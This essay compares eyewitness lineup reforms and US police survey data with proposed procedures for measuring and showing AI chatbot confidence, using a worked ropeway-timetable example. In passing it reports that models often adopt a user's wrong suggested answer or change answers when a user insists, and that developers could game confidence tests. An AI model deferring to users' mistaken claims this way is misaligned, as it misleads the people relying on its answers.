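Gary Wells and five other psychologists wrote the American Psychology-Law Society's 2020 recommendations. They kept four recommendations from 1998, which cover fillers, warning the witness that the offender may be absent, double-blind lineups, and immediate confidence statements. They added that police should interview the witness before the lineup, have evidence against a suspect before including him, film the procedure, avoid testing a witness twice on the same suspect, and avoid showups when a lineup is possible. The rule about prior evidence addresses how police choose suspects, which the five pristine conditions don't. The rule against repeated tests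 would have ruled out Thompson's second lineup.

### How widely police follow the rules

The best recent figures come from *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification* (Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed US law enforcement agencies. The table compares its results for photo lineups with those of a similar survey published in 2013.

| Practice | 2013 survey | 2025 survey |
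|---|---|---|
| The agency has a written policy | 36% | 92% |
| Officers warn that the offender may be absent | 84% | 86% |
| Officers ask for a statement of confidence | 85% | 84% |
| The agency requires video | 21% | 48% |

Written policies and cameras became much more common, but asking witnesses how confident they were did not. For showups, the share of agencies that collected confidence statements seems to have fallen from 85% to 72%, although the two surveys asked about this differently. More than half of the agencies didn't know about the research linking initial confidence with accuracy.

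Only 187 agencies responded, or 22% of those contacted, and most of their answers described 2019. Some questions received answers from fewer than 90 agencies. Most respondents were senior commanders, who may know their agency's policy better than its officers' actual practice.

It is especially unclear from the survey how many agencies use double-blind lineups. When Amendola and colleagues asked who knew which photograph showed the suspect, 55% of agencies named the case detective, 27% the officer running the lineup and 5% the prosecutor, while 13% said none of them knew. The researchers conclude that this 13% probably use double-blind lineups. But a lineup is also double-blind if the detective knows and another officer who doesn't know runs it. Depending on how often that happens, the share of agencies using double-blind lineups could be from about one in eight to three in four.

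Few agencies seem to get their rules directly from the official reports. When setting their photo lineup policies, 68% of agencies had consulted prosecutors, 12% the Justice Department memorandum and 4% the National Research Council's report, although the council may have influenced other guidance they used. Amendola (2026) notes in *Eyewitness Identification in Law Enforcement* that research takes 15 years or more to change practice in many fields, and that researchers and police have different priorities and few chances to meet.

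State laws vary too. By 2018, police in half of the states had adopted new policies, some departments without waiting for legislation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US states change up suspect lineup policies to improve accuracy*. California has required fair fillers, proper instructions, confidence statements, recording and blind administration since 2020, according to the Innocence Project's *Eyewitness Identification Reform in California*. If every officer knows who the suspect is, California and Minnesota allow a "blinded" lineup, in which the officer can't see which photograph the witness is looking at. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Eyewitness Identification Policies Required* sets this as a minimum for the state's model policy.

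Indiana's first such law, passed in 2025, requires fair fillers, the caution and a record of confidence, but not a double-blind lineup (Sanford, 2025, *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*). An officer there could therefore raise a witness's confidence with his tone of voice, record that confidence accurately and still comply with the law. A Florida bill, *HB 875* (Florida House of Representatives, 2026), proposed limiting repeated tests and requiring an evidence-based reason for putting someone in a lineup. *Eyewitness Identification Around the World* compares lineup guidelines from 54 other countries.

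### Turning the rules into AI procedures

Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads*, compared lineups to experiments. The police have a hypothesis about who committed the crime, and they should test it without giving away the answer they expect. A question can also test a chatbot's knowledge, so most of the lineup rules have a counterpart for AI. In the table, "analogy" marks a counterpart inferred from the police rule alone.

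| Rule for police | Counterpart for AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Include fillers who are known to be innocent | Test the model on questions with known answers | Tested |
| Don't let the suspect stand out | Ask a question that doesn't suggest its answer | Suggested answers tested; rewording users' questions is an analogy |
| Warn that the offender may be absent | Let the model say "I don't know" | Tested |
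| Use an officer who doesn't know the suspect | Get a confidence estimate without showing the model the user's view | Partly tested |
| Record confidence immediately | Log the first estimate and keep it visible | Analogy |
| Include only one suspect | Give each factual claim its own confidence | Tested on a small scale |
| Give every witness the same instructions | Always request confidence in the same words | Effect of wording tested; a fixed wording is an analogy |

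**Known answers.** When a witness picks a filler, the police can tell it's a mistake because they know the filler is innocent. A test question likewise reveals an AI's mistake only if the official answer is right. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the official answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the scoring program marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong. Fixing such errors and removing one disputed question raised one model's measured accuracy from 86% to 91% and the other's from 88% to 92%.

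If a witness picks a filler, police know that this witness has made a mistake, but test questions give only the AI's error rate on similar questions.

**A neutral question.** The question "The last ropeway is at 5:30, right?" is more like a showup than a lineup because it suggests one answer. Tran's experiments showed that models often adopt a user's suggested answer even when it is wrong. The software could remove the suggestion and ask the model what time the last ropeway leaves. But a user's information is sometimes good evidence, such as a time read from a sign at the station, and the model should take it into account. The software should therefore show the answer to the neutral question alongside the ordinary answer, not in place of it.

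**Permission to decline.** The National Research Council recommends telling witnesses that the investigation will continue whether or not they choose someone. This makes it easier not to choose. Similarly, when a chatbot declines to answer, it could offer to search for the answer or say where to find it.

Permission alone may make a model more cautious without making it much more accurate, as happened with GPT-4o in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. The test should also include questions that have no answer, such as ones about invented people. Otherwise, developers would test the model only on the equivalent of lineups that contain the offender.

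Police who can't find an officer unaware of the suspect's identity can put the photographs in folders and shuffle them, or turn the screen away from the officer. Getting a blind estimate from a model is easier, because the software can open a new conversation and supply the question and the answer but none of the user's opinions.

Meyer and colleagues tried part of this by asking models to judge their answers in a second request. DeepSeek gave its answers an average confidence of 78%, although 91% were right. An estimate can therefore be free of a user's influence and still be badly calibrated. The experiment doesn't show how much protection blinding would provide, because its questions didn't include a user's opinion. The new conversation also uses the same model, which is likely to repeat its misconceptions.

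If a model changes its answer after a user objects, the screen could keep the first answer and its confidence beside the new ones. This is like telling jurors how sure a witness was at the lineup. But a model's later estimate deserves more weight than a witness's if the model has looked something up in the meantime. The log should therefore show whether the model changed its answer after finding a new source or only after the user insisted.

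A single confidence percentage for a long answer doesn't show which of its claims are doubtful, so each claim needs its own rating. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and rate its confidence in each claim. Another model then checked the claims against Wikipedia. Among the 88 claims that the evidence could settle, average confidence was 92% for supported claims and 83% for contradicted ones, though there were only five of those. The method is therefore practical, but DeepSeek still rated one of the contradicted claims at 90% or higher.

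### One wrong answer, step by step

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot, "The last ropeway down is at 5:30, right?" In this invented example, the last ropeway leaves earlier.

1. Before releasing the model, the developer asks it 1,000 questions about timetables and opening hours. It gives 800 answers a confidence of 90% or more, and 560 of them (70%) are right.
2. The software removes the visitor's suggestion and asks, "What time does the last ropeway down leave?" The model has permission to decline, but it answers 5:30 p.m.
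3. In a new conversation, the model sees the neutral question and the answer, and puts the chance that the answer is right at 92%.
4. The software logs the answer, the 92% and the model's version. It looks up the test results and tells the visitor that about 7 in 10 answers like this one have been right. It also links to the operator's timetable.
5. The visitor says a friend thought it was 6:00, and the model changes its answer to 6:00. The first answer and estimate stay on the screen, with a note that the model found no new source.

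The procedure has given the visitor a better idea of when to check the answer, though it has not corrected it. If the 92% were accurate, checking would be worthwhile only when an error was more than 12.5 times as bad as checking. At 70%, the threshold is about 3.3 times. Someone who could be stranded on a mountain should check in either case. An error about a shop's closing time might be five times as bad as checking, so checking would be worthwhile at 70% but not at 92%.

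The software could instead withhold doubtful answers. Amendola and colleagues suggest that if Thompson made her identification today, police would treat it as no identification unless she reached a set level of confidence, perhaps 80 to 90%. Their comparison of five sets of guidelines lists no such cutoff, so this is closer to a proposal than a description of current rules. An 80% cutoff on measured accuracy would block all 800 of the model's most confident answers, of which 560 are right and 240 are wrong. Showing the estimate and a link seems better when the user can check the answer.

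Developers can also correct confidence with a formula instead of sorting answers into groups. Yeh and colleagues use a method called Platt scaling:

corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(c) + b)

Here c is the original confidence, logit(c) is the natural logarithm of c ÷ (1 − c), and σ converts the result back into a probability. The developer chooses w and b so that the corrected figures match the test results as closely as possible. If w is 0.6 and b is −0.62, a confidence of 92% becomes 70%, and 60% becomes 41%.

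In their system, c is the average confidence that an answer's wording conveys. The system then looks for phrases that convey the corrected figure and whose interpretations vary about as much as those of the original wording. The method also works with other measures of confidence, such as token probabilities.

### What developers can measure that police cannot

A witness to a crime usually makes one important identification, but a developer can test a model on thousands of questions and measure how often it is wrong in each subject. If those error rates are known, the model may not need to state its confidence at all.

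The model's confidence still helps in the example. Suppose 60 of the other 200 answers, those with a confidence below 90%, were right. The model's overall accuracy was then 62%, but it was 70% for the more confident answers and 30% for the less confident ones. A developer who showed 62% beside every answer would lose that distinction. The test results show how often answers at a given confidence level are right, and the confidence level helps separate right answers from wrong ones within a subject.

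The user's question may also differ from the test questions. Suppose 640 of the 800 confident answers were about large transport systems, and 480 of them (75%) were right. The other 160 were about small attractions, and 80 of them (50%) were right. The visitor would see the overall figure of 70%, even though the better estimate for a ropeway on an island is 50%.

The developer could report smaller categories separately, but the estimates would become less precise. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 800 answers and about 8 with 160, and it would be about 22 with only 20 answers about ropeways. Sauer and colleagues raised a similar problem when they objected to judging one witness by the average for a group. Developers can partly solve the problem in their case by writing more questions about ropeways.

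Averages also don't show how a model's errors repeat. If the model has learned the wrong time for this ropeway, it may give that time to nearly everyone who asks. The 70% is an average over a range of questions, so it doesn't mean that seven in ten visitors will get the right time. A popular chatbot could mislead thousands of people in the same way, whereas a mistaken witness usually endangers one defendant.

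For the same reason, agreement between users is little evidence that an answer is correct. Yates told officers to keep witnesses apart so that they couldn't influence one another. Two people who ask the same model in separate conversations haven't influenced each other either, but their answers come from the same source. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the origin of the ambulance, for example, the model repeated the same wrong answer every time. Because users share a source, one user's report could also allow the developer to correct the answer for everyone.

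Error rates can also become misleading when a company releases a new version of a model, which may be better at mathematics and worse at timetables. Meyer and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the versions they tested. Any displayed error rate should apply to a particular version, and when that version changes, the developer should remove the rate until new results are available.

Lineup rules also divide the work among several people. A trained officer asks the questions, jurors weigh the answer, and a judge can exclude it if the procedure was flawed. A chatbot user words the question, judges the answer and acts on it alone, usually with no training and nobody checking the log. Rules for AI would have to work mostly through the software, since no one can train every user to ask neutral questions.

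### The case for requiring a protocol

The police survey is one reason not to rely on voluntary guidance. Over roughly a decade of official advice, the share of agencies that asked witnesses at photo lineups how confident they were did not rise. Some departments improved their procedures before any law required it, but voluntary change has been uneven.

AI companies may have less reason than police to act voluntarily, because people tend to rate confident advice as more useful. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage of showing doubts honestly. A shared format would also let users compare models. This is difficult while companies leave calibration results out of their technical reports, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found they did for nine model families.

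A log would also help investigators after something went wrong. They could see whether the model's confidence had been low from the beginning, whether its answer had changed under pressure, and whether the software had shown the user any uncertainty. Without a log, they might have only the user's recollection, and the feedback experiments show that people's memory of earlier confidence can be unreliable.

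A company and its users may not want every conversation kept, just as some witnesses don't want police to film them. The log could stay in the user's account, and the company could publish error rates from test questions rather than users' conversations.

### The case against, and some replies

**Resources.** Some police objected that double-blind lineups needed more officers, and the National Research Council replied that computers or shuffled folders could keep lineups blind cheaply. For AI, a blind confidence estimate requires a second, short request for each answer. Software could make that request only for factual claims that matter to the user's decision. In Meyer and colleagues' test, confidence stated with the answer separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a blind estimate did, without an extra request.

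Checking test answers is probably the larger expense. In the test of biographical claims, the checker model labelled 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers inspected them and changed 15 of the labels to "supported" or "insufficient evidence." A fully automatic test would have greatly overstated the number of false claims, so people need to check at least a sample of the results for each new version.

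A developer could game a test of a model's confidence by training the model on the questions, or by choosing mostly easy ones to hide how often it is wrong on hard ones. An outside organization could keep the questions secret, replace them regularly and publish results by subject and difficulty. It should also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so that a model couldn't score well by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy.

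These measures would make cheating harder, but developers could still focus on the subjects they expected the organization to test. Similarly, police can have a good written policy and still run a bad lineup, which is one reason to film the procedure as well as write it down.

**False assurance.** An official-looking percentage may persuade people to trust an answer they would otherwise have checked. Meyer and colleagues warn that this is a particular danger when people use a model for questions unlike those in the test. In the ropeway example, the visitor would see 70% for a kind of question that the model answers correctly 50% of the time.

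When the software has no relevant test results, it should say so instead of showing a percentage. This only partly answers the objection, because the software will sometimes fail to recognize questions that are unlike those in the test. The objection is strong against displaying a precise figure beside every answer, but weaker against publishing error rates for well-tested subjects, because readers can see what those rates cover.

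People often respond to expressions of doubt, but these do little good when users ignore them, as some will, especially when checking is inconvenient. The software could check the doubtful answers itself. In the earlier example, a model gave 50 wrong answers out of 1,000, and 30 of them were among the 100 it had marked as doubtful. If the software looked up those 100 answers in a reliable source, it could correct up to 30 errors without asking the user to do anything. It would miss the 20 errors among the unmarked answers.

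Indiana's lineup law similarly requires police who identify a suspect with facial recognition software to find other evidence before they put him in a lineup. Under the law, even a confident match is only a reason to investigate. This is sensible because the software looks for faces that resemble the offender's, so it may pick out an innocent lookalike whom a witness then mistakes for the offender. Meyer and colleagues likewise recommend using a model's confidence to decide when to check its answer elsewhere.

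Lineup rules can stay in place after the evidence for them weakens. Researchers once thought that showing photographs one at a time prevented mistaken identifications better than showing them together. By 2014 the National Research Council considered the question unresolved, and the 2017 memorandum allowed both methods. Yet 61% of agencies in the 2025 survey used only the one-at-a-time method, and 12% said their state required it. Amendola and colleagues believe that showing the photographs together may be slightly better, although several of them have argued for that view for years.

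A detailed AI protocol could become outdated much faster. Requiring a blind second estimate by law would be a mistake while researchers know so little about how well it works. A safer rule would require developers to publish how often answers were right at each level of displayed confidence, by subject and model version, but let them choose how to produce the confidence estimates. They could then adopt a better method without waiting for the law to change.
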